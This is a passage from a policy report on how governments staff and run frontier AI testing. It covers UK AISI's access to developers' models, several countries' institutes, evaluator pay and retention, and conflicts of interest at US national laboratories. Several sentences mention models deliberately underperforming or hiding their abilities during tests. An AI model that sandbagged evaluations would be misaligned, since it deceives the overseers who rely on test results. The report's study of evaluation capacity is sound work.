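The institute has more than 100 technical staff but can't do everything itself, so it works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, on chemical and biological weapons and other security risks. Dstl is the closest equivalent in Britain's arrangement to the American weapons laboratories, but it's a government body, so the institute doesn't need a private operator's agreement to use it. The institute also has a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse and works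 with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, was the institute's interim director before de Zoete.

Security clearance is one reason for these links. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, which helps it find good engineers. But the highest British clearance usually requires at least ten years' residence. An engineer who moved to Britain last year could test a model's hacking skills but probably couldn't work on the most secret questions about weapons, whereas Dstl and GCHQ already have people who can.

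Contractors such as SpecterOps supply test environments, which leaves some of the know-how outside government, as with CAISSI's chemistry benchmark.

The AI Security Institute gives grants to outside researchers. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects of its Alignment Project, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, with total funding of £27 million from the institute and its partners. These researchers might find a better way to detect a model that hides its abilities, which the institute could then use. But most of them aren't available to test models on request, so officials can't ask them about a model due for release next week.

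The institute also gives away some of its tools, including Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations. A small testing body elsewhere can start with Inspect and spend its money on test questions and experts.

### Access by permission

UK AISI most needs developers' models, but it still gets them only by voluntary agreement. In July 2025, a minister was asked whether the institute would get statutory powers and replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

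This worked well for a long time. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of the few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release (the Lords proceedings). Developers had reasons to cooperate. The institute found flaws they could fix, it had no product to sell, and a company could tell customers that government experts had examined its model.

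Anthropic then withheld Mythos 5.1, as De Zoete acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which relays a report by Politico, the company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts the Mythos 5.1 decision as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

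The American rule has some logic. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received models that could attack them. But the rule makes British testers wait for the American testers, who are the ones short of staff. If a developer allows three weeks for testing before release and the US review takes two, UK AISI has one week left. That might be enough time to run the 32-step attack, but not a trial with human volunteers.

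The institute had still tested GPT-6 Astra before release, as de Zoete pointed out. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that it was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also reports his caution that when "you're reliant on someone else's technology" you have to be realistic about how permanent any outcome is. He was nonetheless confident about the latest models because of talks with the US government.

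Outsiders can't easily check how complete this access is. In the written answer of January 2026, Narayan refused to say which other developers had let UK AISI test their models before release, saying that the government gives no running commentary. Ministers have since named Mythos, Fable, Astra and Argon, all of them good news. The gap over Mythos 5.1 became public through a letter to MPs. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article that otherwise admires the institute, says strict non-disclosure agreements bind staff, so they can't supply the missing details.

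More money wouldn't fix this. A British law could require a test before a company sells a model in Britain, but the company could respond by selling there later or not at all. The law also couldn't easily compel an American firm to hand over a model that the US government has told it to keep in the United States, and Britain has no leading developer of its own. Only open-weight models avoid this problem.

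### Countries that used an existing institution

UK AISI also coordinates an international network of testing bodies. According to a minister's statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), UK AISI took on this role in December 2025, and the network has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Canada, Singapore and Kenya. Several members have no equivalent of UK AISI and gave the work to an existing laboratory, university or agency.

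South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory, with plans for about 30 staff. ETRI could provide the institute with offices and computers and employ its staff from the first day. A Korean AI law that took effect in January 2026 gives the government a legal basis for running the institute, which neither UK AISI nor CAISSI has.

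In December 2025 South Korea's science ministry announced the results of a safety evaluation of Kanana Essence 1.5, a language model from the Korean company Kakao. The institute worked on the evaluation with the Telecommunications Technology Association, which sets standards and certifies products. Kakao's model did better than similarly sized versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's 0.3 model. Those were small models from 2024, so the comparison is of little use for judging frontier models. The evaluation was more useful as practice and as a check on a product that many Koreans might use.

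In May 2024, Singapore chose the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University to test AI. The government had founded the centre two years earlier with S$50 million for research into trustworthy technology, including ways to share data without exposing it. That money also pays for work other than AI testing, so it can't be compared with UK AISI's budget. University researchers can publish freely and train students, which helps renew expertise, but they are further from the officials who have to act on the results.

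In 2025 Singapore led a joint test with other members of the network to see whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English, a question that American and British testers had mostly neglected. The teams translated prompts into languages including Malay, Telugu, Farsi and Swahili, and put more than 6,000 prompts in all to two open-weight models. The prompts covered five areas, including violent crime, privacy and attempts to get around the safeguards. Both people and an AI model marked the answers.

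The safeguards and the reliability of the AI marker both varied with the language and the type of harm. People therefore have to check the marking, which makes it harder to test cheaply in many languages. A team in London would have had trouble doing this alone, however large its budget, because the work required native speakers who understood what a harmful answer looks like in their own country, and such experts were scarce.

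These Korean and Singaporean tests used models that were open or came from a domestic company, so no American developer had to hand over an unreleased frontier model. Britain's access to such models may have little to do with placing its testers in a dedicated body rather than an existing institution, because Britain also started earlier and spent far more.

France's National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA), announced in January 2025, is a network of four existing organisations rather than a new legal body. It sits under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. The four members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, a government office with expertise in digital platforms, and the national metrology and testing laboratory (LNE). LNE had tested AI systems such as speech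 recognition for years, so France began with people who knew how to design a fair measurement. The weakness is that each member has its own director and its own work, so all four may have to agree on whose staff will carry out an urgent test.

Canada divided the work between two bodies in November 2024. Its AI Safety Institute, which is part of the industry ministry, has C$50 million over five years. The National Research Council, the government's own laboratory, carries out projects that the government requests, while CIFAR, a research charity, funds independent academics. A minister can therefore send a question to government scientists without interrupting the academics' work, but the two programs share a small budget.

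In February 2024, Japan placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already worked on computer security and professional examinations. The institute at first produced mostly guidance, including a guide to red-teaming that companies could use themselves. It had about 30 staff in late 2025, when the government said it wanted to expand the institute towards the size of Britain's.

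## Keeping experts and their knowledge

Japan wants a testing institute about the size of Britain's, so it will have to hire dozens of people whom AI companies also want. It will then have to keep them, because a government gains little from an evaluator who leaves after a year without training anyone else.

### What each employer pays

NIST has advertised CAISI's evaluator jobs in the top two of its five pay bands for scientists and engineers. In Washington, band IV pays $121,785 to $187,093 for staff who don't supervise others, and band V pays from $169,279 to a ceiling of $197,200 (NIST, 2026). The ceiling barely changes from year to year. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a notice from December 2025, listed a top salary of $195,200 for an AI research scientist.

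CAISSI's other office is in San Francisco, close to many of the companies whose models it tests. Pay bands start higher there, but the maximum salary is the same, according to NIST (2026). Band V in San Francisco therefore covers only $12,250, from $184,950 to $197,200, and an evaluator at the top of band IV would get no raise from a promotion to band V.

The federal pay ceiling doesn't apply to staff at contractor-run laboratories. This makes little difference to junior staff. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Research Engineer (Scientist 1/2)*, a 2026 notice for its Trustworthy and Reliable AI Laboratory, lists a salary that starts below $100,000. But senior staff can earn more than anyone on NIST's scale. Los Alamos's *Computer Scientist (Scientist 2/3)* lists a top salary of $215,900, and its *Senior Artificial Intelligence Research Scientist (Scientist 4)*, a 2025 notice from a group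 that applies AI to nuclear deterrence, lists $260,800. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory offered up to $222,564 for a software job that involves AI search tools.

UK AISI has five pay levels for technical staff, from £65,000 to £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* (2026). The table converts these at $1.33 to the pound. Its last two rows show two and five times the 2026 federal pay cap, based on the Federation of American Scientists' estimates.

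| Employer and job | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| NIST, Washington, top two science bands | $121,785–$197,200 |
| Los Alamos, early-career AI engineer | $96,600–$176,000 |
| Los Alamos, mid-level computer scientist (Scientist 3) | $128,000–$215,900 |
| Los Alamos, senior AI scientist (2025) | $150,300–$260,800 |
| Livermore, software specialist | $175,530–$222,564 |
| UK AISI, technical staff | about $86,000–$193,000 |
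| AI company, new PhD graduate (estimate) | about $394,000 |
| AI company, senior researcher (estimate) | $986,000 or more |

A national laboratory can probably outbid NIST for a good engineer, but neither can match OpenAI's pay. Los Alamos's best offer is $63,600 above NIST's pay ceiling, which closes about 8% of the gap between that ceiling and a senior researcher's pay at an AI company.

These figures are limited because a job notice gives the range an employer might pay, and most people earn less than the top of it. The jobs also differ. The junior engineer at Los Alamos would mostly build prototypes for military and intelligence users, and none of the laboratory jobs mainly involves testing whether a company's new model is dangerous. Reliable figures for what AI companies pay evaluators are hard to find, so the last two rows use one organisation's estimate for researchers in general.

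UK AISI's top salary is slightly below NIST's ceiling, so higher pay at the top doesn't explain its larger staff. To work around civil service pay scales, the institute adds a "technical allowance" of £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605 at the highest level, for a total of £145,000. It pays 28.97% of the base salary into the employee's pension, about £21,600 a year. The same share of the total would be about £42,000.

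IT Jobs Watch's copy of an older notice, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, shows that the top package was already £145,000 in 2025, made up of a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance. The government has since moved £5,835 from the allowance to the base, which adds about £1,700 to the pension contribution but nothing to take-home pay. Pay for evaluators at the top level has therefore fallen after inflation.

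Public employers also compete on things other than pay. UK AISI offers early access to several companies' models, time and money for training, and the chance to publish. Publishing is valuable to researchers because it helps them get their next job. CAISSI's pause in publishing its assessments may therefore have left it with fewer applicants as well as fewer readers.

### Hiring powers and clearances

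The federal government can hire faster when candidates are scarce. Under direct-hire authority, an agency doesn't have to rate and rank applicants or give veterans their usual preference. In 2026 NIST used this authority to look for a cyber evaluator for CAISI, citing a severe shortage of candidates, and used it again to look for someone to test biological models.

Applicants for the cyber job still needed US citizenship, a degree with enough computing or mathematics, at least a year of advanced experience in offensive hacking, and a current top secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence. This excluded gifted hackers without a degree and engineers at AI companies who had never held a clearance. The conditions probably favour people from the military and intelligence agencies, who may know a lot about attacks but much less about getting a model to show its full ability.

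The job was also insecure. NIST could extend the appointment to a maximum of four years, but it could also require a one-year trial. Employment would end after the trial unless the agency certified in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". Someone leaving a permanent job would have to accept that risk along with lower pay.

In late September 2026, an evaluator looking for a new job could apply to OpenAI but not to CAISSI. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams on 30 September, including the chemical and biological team and the cyber team, and none was hiring. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had 817 openings. Most were in sales, data centers and other work unrelated to testing, but they included research jobs on frontier evaluations and a data scientist job on its preparedness team, which works on severe risks.

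CAISI can bring in people without giving them federal jobs. In late 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentioned guest researchers and arrangements with nonprofits, and one CAISI team accepts researchers through a National Academies program. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), an advocacy brief, proposes a reserve of technologists who would help the government without giving up their private careers. It also recommends that the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, use its powers to raise technical salaries. Guests and reservists fill gaps quickly, but they take what they learn back to their main employer. Higher salaries would do more to keep people.

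Some employers wait for new hires to get clearances, while others require them in advance. Los Alamos will have the engineer it hires apply for a Q clearance, which DOE uses for nuclear weapons secrets, and for access to sensitive intelligence; already holding a clearance is an advantage but not a requirement. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Senior Computer Scientist* (2026) required an active Q or top secret clearance for a fixed-term job. UK AISI sponsors its recruits. Its biology post requires both security clearance, for which candidates should normally have lived in Britain for five years, and the stricter Developed Vetting. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* suggests two years or more for security clearance, so an applicant would have to check which rule applied.

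Reliable figures for how long AI evaluators wait for vetting are also hard to find, and none of these employers promises a date. A long wait matters most when people don't stay long. If vetting took nine months and a recruit left after three years, the agency would get 27 months of classified work, a quarter less than it might have planned for. The recruit could do unclassified tests while waiting. This is easier at UK AISI, which has many cyber tasks, than on a team set up to question models about weapons design.

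### Who has left

The best figures on recent departures cover NIST as a whole. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of the agency's roughly 3,400 employees. NIST eventually lost more, though through resignations and other departures. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that the agency lost more than 700 positions in about a year, roughly a fifth of that workforce.

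The Information Technology Laboratory, which runs NIST's separate program for comparing AI models on private data, lost about 89 people in one year, or about 24% of its staff, leaving 289. The loss rate excludes CAISI, which reports directly to NIST's director, but it shows how many colleagues with similar skills the same agency lost.

Similar losses may have slowed NIST's encryption testing program. The program checks whether security products meet federal standards, and its last 30 projects took an average of 348 days each. It had cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. CyberScoop reports that the program's manager told a federal advisory board it had done so "in spite of the loss" of staff and would be further ahead if those people had stayed. A developer about to release a model won't wait 348 days, so a short-staffed CAISI would more likely skip a test than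 build up a backlog.

No reliable public figure exists for the share of CAISSI's evaluators who leave each year. ABC News reports that CAISSI "has experienced departures" but gives no number. Two directors left within three months in 2026, and the administration planned to move three more senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters. Those three would still work for the government but may spend less time on tests.

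The harm may take a while to show. When the cuts were first expected, a former senior Commerce official told Axios (2025) that turning away from AI safety might have no short-term effect, but that seeing less of the most powerful models would be dangerous later. CAISI completed dozens of evaluations after the cuts, which fits the first part of that prediction, but outsiders can't tell whether the evaluations became shallower.

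UK AISI has also lost senior people. Its careers page quotes Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal as its former chief scientist and former research director. No reliable figure is available for its overall turnover either, and two departures from an institute with more than 100 technical staff are little evidence of it, but both men set the institute's scientific direction.

There is even less evidence on the laboratories. They employ over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill that would have had DOE hire and train at least 500 more for AI. It is hard to find figures for how many of these staff evaluate AI, or how many have left for AI companies or lost their jobs to budget cuts. That the laboratories keep their AI testers better than CAISI does is therefore a guess for now, though a reasonable one for weapons designers,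 who have few other potential employers.

### The arithmetic of retention

A simple formula shows how much the missing figures matter. If a share *a* of the staff leaves each year, and everyone is equally likely to go, then (1 − *a*)^*t* of the original team is left after *t* years. This is the result for a team of 40:

| Share leaving each year | Original members left after 3 years | Time until half have gone | Hires a year to stay at 40 |
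|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 29 | 6.6 years | 4 |
| 20% | about 20 | 3.1 years | 8 |
| 30% | about 14 | 1.9 years | 12 |

All three teams nominally have 40 people. If a recruit needs six months of clearance and training before contributing much, the team with 10% annual turnover loses two person-years of work a year, and the team with 30% turnover loses six. Experienced staff also have to do the training, and the team with 30% turnover has fewer of them.

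CAISSI's teams are small, which makes the problem worse. Suppose only two people know how to run a particular biological test. If 10% of staff leave each year, the chance that both will have gone within three years is about 7%. If 30% leave each year, it is about 43%. Training a third person would cut that 43% chance of losing everyone who can run the test to about 28%, and training a fourth would cut it to about 19%. This is a good reason to have people work outside their specialty now and then, even though it slows them down.

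The formula is probably too optimistic. The people most likely to leave are often those whom AI companies want most, so a team that loses a tenth of its members may lose much more than a tenth of its skill. The formula also applies only if the team can replace the people who leave. While CAISSI isn't hiring, a 20% annual departure rate would cut a staff of 40 to 32 within a year.

Headcount is also misleading when staff split their time between projects. If 100 specialists at a laboratory can each spend a fifth of their time on AI testing, together they supply 20 person-years of work a year, half as much as 40 full-time evaluators.

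How those hours are arranged also matters. If all 100 specialists stopped their other work at once, they could give a new model a little over ten weeks of full-time attention, which no dedicated body could match, but their own programs would be unlikely to allow it. If they test for one day a week instead, each of them needs five years to get one year's practice, and by then the models they practised on will be long obsolete. Part-time work is a better fit for a chemist who marks a model's answers than for an engineer who has to know the latest ways to elicit them.

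An agency comparing bids should ask which experts each bidder would assign, for how many hours and how soon. A promise of "six named people, full-time, within two weeks of a request" is more useful than one of "access to 100 experts".

### What remains when people go

A private set of questions with a marking guide is the most durable thing an evaluator leaves behind. A newcomer can put the same questions to next year's model and compare the scores. But the set loses value once models answer nearly all the questions correctly, or if a question leaks, and the newcomer may not know how to write harder replacements. If a contractor wrote the questions, the agency also needs the right to keep them.

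Software lasts well if someone maintains it. UK AISI's Inspect would still run evaluations if its authors left, and the many other organisations that use it could help fix it. A cyber range is more fragile because it contains dozens of programs that must keep working together. The person who built it may be the only one who knows that a certain password has to be reset before each run.

Good records let people reinterpret old results. If testers in 2027 find a new sign that a model is deliberately underperforming, they can search the 2026 transcripts for it, provided someone kept them along with the instructions, tools, token limit and exact model version. If only the final score was kept, they would have to run the test again, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then.

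Threat knowledge changes the most slowly, and a laboratory can write much of it down in classified files. For example, NNSA has a list of warning signs for conversations about nuclear topics that other people can use. If the experts who wrote it left, Anthropic's classifier would still run, but revising the list would require someone who knows why each sign is on it.

Judgement is much harder to store. An experienced evaluator may notice that a model's wrong answers are oddly similar and suspect that it is deliberately underperforming, or know from past tests that it does better when asked to write code than when asked for advice. In its cyber notice, NIST asked for people who could turn technical results into the "so what" for senior officials, a skill that takes practice and usually some mistakes to learn.

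Evaluators who leave also take their working relationships with them. An evaluator who has worked with a company's engineers for two years can find out in an afternoon why a model keeps crashing, while a newcomer may need several days of a one-week test.

An agency can partly measure how well its records preserve its experts' knowledge by asking a recent recruit to repeat a test from the year before, using only the files. If the recruit gets the same score on the same model, the records are good enough. If not, the agency has found out what only a particular person knew, ideally while that person still works there.

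### A reactor code that outlasted its authors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has relied on contracted expertise for over 40 years. In 1982, three years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Sandia National Laboratories began developing a computer program called MELCOR for the commission. Sandia still maintains the program, which simulates severe reactor accidents.

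MELCOR divides a power plant into connected spaces, such as the reactor vessel and the building around it. It calculates how water, steam, heat and radioactive material move between them as the fuel overheats and melts. An analyst can use it to estimate, for example, how soon radioactive material would start to escape after a total loss of power. The commission used it in a large 2012 study of possible accidents at two American plants, and Sandia used it to reconstruct what happened inside the reactors at Fukushima.

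Almost none of the people who started the project can still be working on it. Even if only 5% of a team left each year, only about a tenth of the original members would remain after 44 years, and at 10% a year only about 1% would. Sandia kept the expertise by replacing people while enough experienced staff were still there to teach the new ones.

The work at Sandia also continued through changes of contractor. AT&T ran the lab when the work began, Martin Marietta (soon part of Lockheed Martin) took over in 1993, and a Honeywell subsidiary followed in 2017. Under this kind of contract, the scientists normally keep their jobs when the operator changes. An agency that hires a commercial firm lacks this protection, because a firm that loses the contract may move its experts to other work.

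Steady demand is probably the main reason MELCOR has lasted so long. The commission has to judge reactor safety every year, and it has the legal right to research help from other agencies and a budget to pay for it. A young engineer at Sandia could therefore expect the work to continue long enough to be worth learning. An occasional order from CAISI for a single test would give a laboratory much less reason to train anyone.

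Others can also inspect much of the knowledge. MELCOR has manuals, and its developers check it against experiments and real accidents. Regulators and researchers in many other countries use it, so they find errors that one small team might miss. When Sandia moved the program to a newer version of its programming language, and later extended it to reactors cooled by gas, molten salt or sodium, the staff could compare the new results with old ones.

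The commission kept its own technical judgement when it handed over the programming. Its research staff manage the work, decide which problems Sandia should study, and run MELCOR themselves. Reactor owners often use MAAP, a rival program owned by the industry's Electric Power Research Institute. When engineers compared the two programs on the Fukushima accident, an important reason the results differed was how easily each program lets gas flow through a collapsed core. A regulator without technical staff would have seen only that two respected institutions had reached different answers.

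CAISI, or any other agency that buys AI tests, would need staff who can specify a test and check the laboratory's report. They would have to write a question that a test can answer, check whether the laboratory gave the model the right tools and enough tokens, read a sample of the transcripts, and rerun part of the test. They would also have to recognize when a low score comes from poor elicitation.

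Such a team can be small, but one person isn't enough. Four people at NIST's pay ceiling, plus an assumed 30% for benefits, would cost about $1 million a year, a tenth of CAISSI's regular budget. They would also have to run some tests themselves. If they only read other people's reports, within a year or two they would no longer know what a good test of a current model looks like.

The comparison with MELCOR is limited because AI changes much faster than the physics of reactor accidents. Steam reacts with hot zirconium just as it did in 1982, so a result that Sandia checked decades ago is still useful. UK AISI has estimated that AI cyber capabilities double about every four months. If that rate continued, a standard five-year agreement with a laboratory would cover about 15 doublings. Evaluators may have weeks to adapt to a new AI model, whereas MELCOR's developers have had years to adapt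 to each new kind of reactor.

Experiments can show that MELCOR, a computer code that simulates reactor accidents, is wrong about how fuel melts. AI testers have no equally firm way to check whether they have found the most a model can do, because someone may discover a better way of prompting it after the test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also require a reactor's owner to hand over the plant's details, whereas the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has to ask developers for their models.

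The comparison therefore holds best for the parts of testing that change slowly. A laboratory could maintain a classified collection of chemical or nuclear questions for decades, much as Sandia has maintained MELCOR, if an agency paid for the work every year.

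## Conflicts of interest at the laboratories

An agency that used a laboratory for decades would have to trust the laboratory's impartiality as well as its expertise. DOE promotes AI, builds AI systems, and accepts models and computing power from companies whose products its laboratories may test. If a team at Los Alamos found that a model from OpenAI, one of DOE's partners, could help someone build a weapon, the government might restrict a tool that the team's colleagues use every day.

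A conflict of interest can affect test results even if nobody lies. Testers decide how long to keep trying after a model refuses, and whether a partly correct answer counts as help. A tester who wants the model to pass can make each of these choices in its favour without noticing.

### What DOE and the companies give each other

Most of the ties come from the Genesis Mission, DOE's program to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order requires the energy secretary to have AI models trained on federal scientific data, set up partnerships with companies that have advanced AI, and write policies on intellectual property, cybersecurity and the vetting of outside partners. It has no provision on conflicts of interest, so these fall under DOE's ordinary rules.

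A month later DOE announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations to Advance the Genesis Mission*, 2025). They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, the five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI. A DOE laboratory that helped CAISI test any of their models would be testing a product of its department's partner.

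A memorandum alone ties a company only loosely to DOE. DOE's memorandum with OpenAI sets up a framework for sharing information and leaves specific projects to later agreements, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). FedScoop reported that another signatory, Radical AI, had no active project with DOE when it signed.

OpenAI has much closer practical ties to the laboratories. In August 2025 Los Alamos announced that it was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that scientists at all three weapons laboratories share. According to NNSA (2025), the planned uses include studies of aging plutonium and work on guardrails against biological threats, and staff across the national laboratories regularly use OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications.

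The companies also benefit. At an event that OpenAI helped organise, more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and gave feedback for use in developing future systems. If one of those laboratories later tests such a system, it may be checking a product that its own staff helped improve.

*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the think tank CSIS, identifies data as another benefit. AI companies are running short of good training material from the internet, while the laboratories hold decades of scientific records and can produce new data with detailed simulations. CSIS mainly worries that spies could steal what the partners share. It also reports that Congress gave DOE $150 million through 2026 for the laboratories to work with industry on new AI models, so the laboratories build AI as well as use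 it.

In October 2026, eleven technology companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing to the Genesis Mission. According to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*, the chipmaker Nvidia promised $1 billion, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. Anthropic made its pledge about seven months after the president ordered agencies to stop using its technology.

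The value of these pledges is uncertain. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* notes that they consist of credits and tools, not cash, and that the White House hasn't explained how it valued them or when the companies will deliver. If OpenAI valued its $200 million pledge at the prices it charges customers, fulfilling it could cost the company much less. More than 15 agencies will share the credits, so DOE's laboratories will get only some of them.

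Companies and laboratories also work in the same research teams. DOE required large teams applying for part of a $293 million Genesis fund to include a private partner. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that more companies took part in the first 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits. DOE and NNSA institutions lead 87 of these projects (Skinner, 2026). The teams typically keep ownership of their inventions, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, so a laboratory could share ownership of a valuable invention with a company whose model it has to test.

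### Which interests the evidence shows

A tester has a financial interest if they or their employer stand to gain or lose money from the result. The evidence that the laboratories as a whole have such an interest is weak. DOE's facilities contracts totaled more than $36 billion in 2023. Even if companies delivered all their Genesis pledges in one year, and only to DOE's sites, they would equal about 7% of that amount.

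The Genesis Mission itself depends on the companies much more. Its director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that partnerships mattered because limited funding was holding it back. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* puts industry's total commitments at $2.5 billion, while a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work in fiscal 2027. A Genesis manager has a financial reason not to offend OpenAI that a Livermore chemist paid from the weapons budget largely lacks.

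That difference could shrink if DOE moved more of its research money into Genesis. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) reports that Gil disputed claims that DOE was already doing this.

DOE's institutional interest, meaning its stake in the result because of its goals, is much better documented. The president has told DOE to make AI succeed in science, and DOE has promised to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. An unfavourable finding about a widely used model could slow that work. Some of DOE's testing belongs to the same program, the Genesis Mission. Livermore's Mjölnir testbed for power-grid AI is part of DOE's effort to advance the mission, according to *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* (Edwards, 2026).

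But some of DOE's other goals favour strict testing. NNSA exists partly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so its specialists would have a strong reason to report a model that helped with weapon design. A laboratory that wants more money for AI testing might exaggerate the danger. DOE's interest in promoting AI is probably a bigger problem when DOE judges whether a scientific assistant is reliable enough to use than when NNSA looks for nuclear risks.

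Familiarity with a model is also well documented, but it isn't a conflict of interest. Daily use can make testers trust a model too much, but it can also make the model look more dangerous than its rivals. If testers have used OpenAI's models for two years and xAI's for a week, they will probably get more out of OpenAI's. That would make a comparison of the two companies unfair even if the testers had no preference.

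There is no public evidence that a laboratory has softened a result to help a partner. Outsiders would have trouble finding out, because NNSA keeps its results secret.

CAISSI also has some ties to the Genesis Mission. Its parent agency, NIST, joined in August 2026 and announced that it would contribute through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). CAISSI isn't one of those centers, so its interest is less direct than that of a laboratory that runs a partner's model on its own supercomputer.

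### How far the laboratories' rules reach

Defenders of the laboratories can argue that close work with companies makes them better testers. NNSA and Anthropic needed a year of joint red-teaming before they could build their nuclear classifier, and an outsider without access to Claude couldn't have done it. The laboratories also don't depend on developers' fees, which a private evaluator might. Most must follow the FFRDC rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure to their sponsors.

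These rules mainly protect DOE from the organisations that run its laboratories, and do much less to protect other agencies from DOE's own interests. When a company gives the Genesis Mission free access to a model, DOE is the one accepting the gift, so disclosing it to DOE tells it nothing new. CAISI needs to know about such gifts, but it is an outside customer, and the FFRDC rules don't clearly entitle it to a list of the models and credits a laboratory has received.

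Congress also allows the laboratories to do joint research with companies, and the Genesis order calls for more of it. A federal official makes a certification before DOE accepts another agency's order for work, but that certification doesn't cover whether the laboratory is doing research with the company whose model it will test.

The gap is wider for staff who later join an AI company. Federal law limits what former officials may do for a new employer, and it generally bars current officials from handling matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job. These restrictions apply to CAISI's civil servants but usually not to employees of the contractors that run the laboratories, who are bound mainly by the management contract and the laboratory's own policies. Laboratories can enforce such policies unevenly. DOE's Inspector General found, for example, that Pacific Northwest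 had failed to get some required disclosures from consultants.

A scientist who hopes to earn several times as much at OpenAI has a reason to go easy on its model, whoever employs the scientist now. Banning testers from moving to developers would make it even harder to hire good ones. CAISSI could instead require in its order that anyone discussing a job with the developer step aside from the test. It could also ask the laboratory to disclose its joint projects with the developer and keep staff who work on those projects off the testing team.

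### How nuclear regulation divided the work

Nuclear power posed the same problem decades earlier. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and judged whether reactors were safe. Critics thought its promotional role was weakening its safety oversight, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and divided its work. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. A second new agency took over research, weapons and the laboratories, and became part of DOE three years later.

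The Nuclear Regulatory Commission started without laboratories of its own. The 1974 law that created it encouraged it to buy work from the national laboratories without seeking other bids, as the commission's top manager explained in *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* (Callan, 1998). For more than 20 years, the laboratories of the Department of Energy (DOE) carried out most of the commission's research and technical assistance. This seldom caused a conflict of interest, because the commission mostly regulated private power companies, and DOE had no licence at stake in those cases.

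Congress had separated the officials who made the decisions, but both agencies still used the same experts. Under Section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who wants to do research, evaluation or technical support for the commission must disclose anything that might prevent them from giving "impartial, technically sound, or objective assistance or advice". The commission can go ahead only if it finds a conflict unlikely or decides that the arrangement is in the country's best interest anyway. If the work is vital and only someone with a conflict can do it satisfactorily, the commission can grant a waiver, but it must reduce the conflict as far as practicable.

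Callan applied section 170A to the laboratories task by task. They could train the commission's staff, run licensing exams for reactor operators, collect data without analysing it, and study commercial reactors. They couldn't review an application from DOE or help the commission interpret a rule that applied to DOE, even in a case about someone else. For example, if DOE's research reactors came under the commission's rules, a DOE laboratory that advised on a university's reactor could influence how the commission later treated DOE.

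Callan saw another source of conflict in the laboratories' commercial work. Congress had told DOE to pass government technology on to industry, and this work had begun to compete with the commission's projects for the laboratories' attention. It could also give a laboratory ties to companies that the commission regulated. Such ties are closer to DOE's relationship with OpenAI than the licensing cases are, because DOE is OpenAI's partner and nobody is asking the laboratories to judge an application from DOE.

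### A separate center for nuclear waste

Checking each task for conflicts of interest wasn't enough for nuclear waste. A 1982 law required the Department of Energy (DOE) to apply for a licence to build an underground repository for highly radioactive waste, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to decide whether the design was safe. DOE controlled the laboratories and was paying the best-qualified ones to work on its side of the case. Private firms were winning DOE contracts larger than any the commission could offer. The commission expected the process to last 20 to 25 years and feared that a licensing board would reject advice from experts with ties to DOE.

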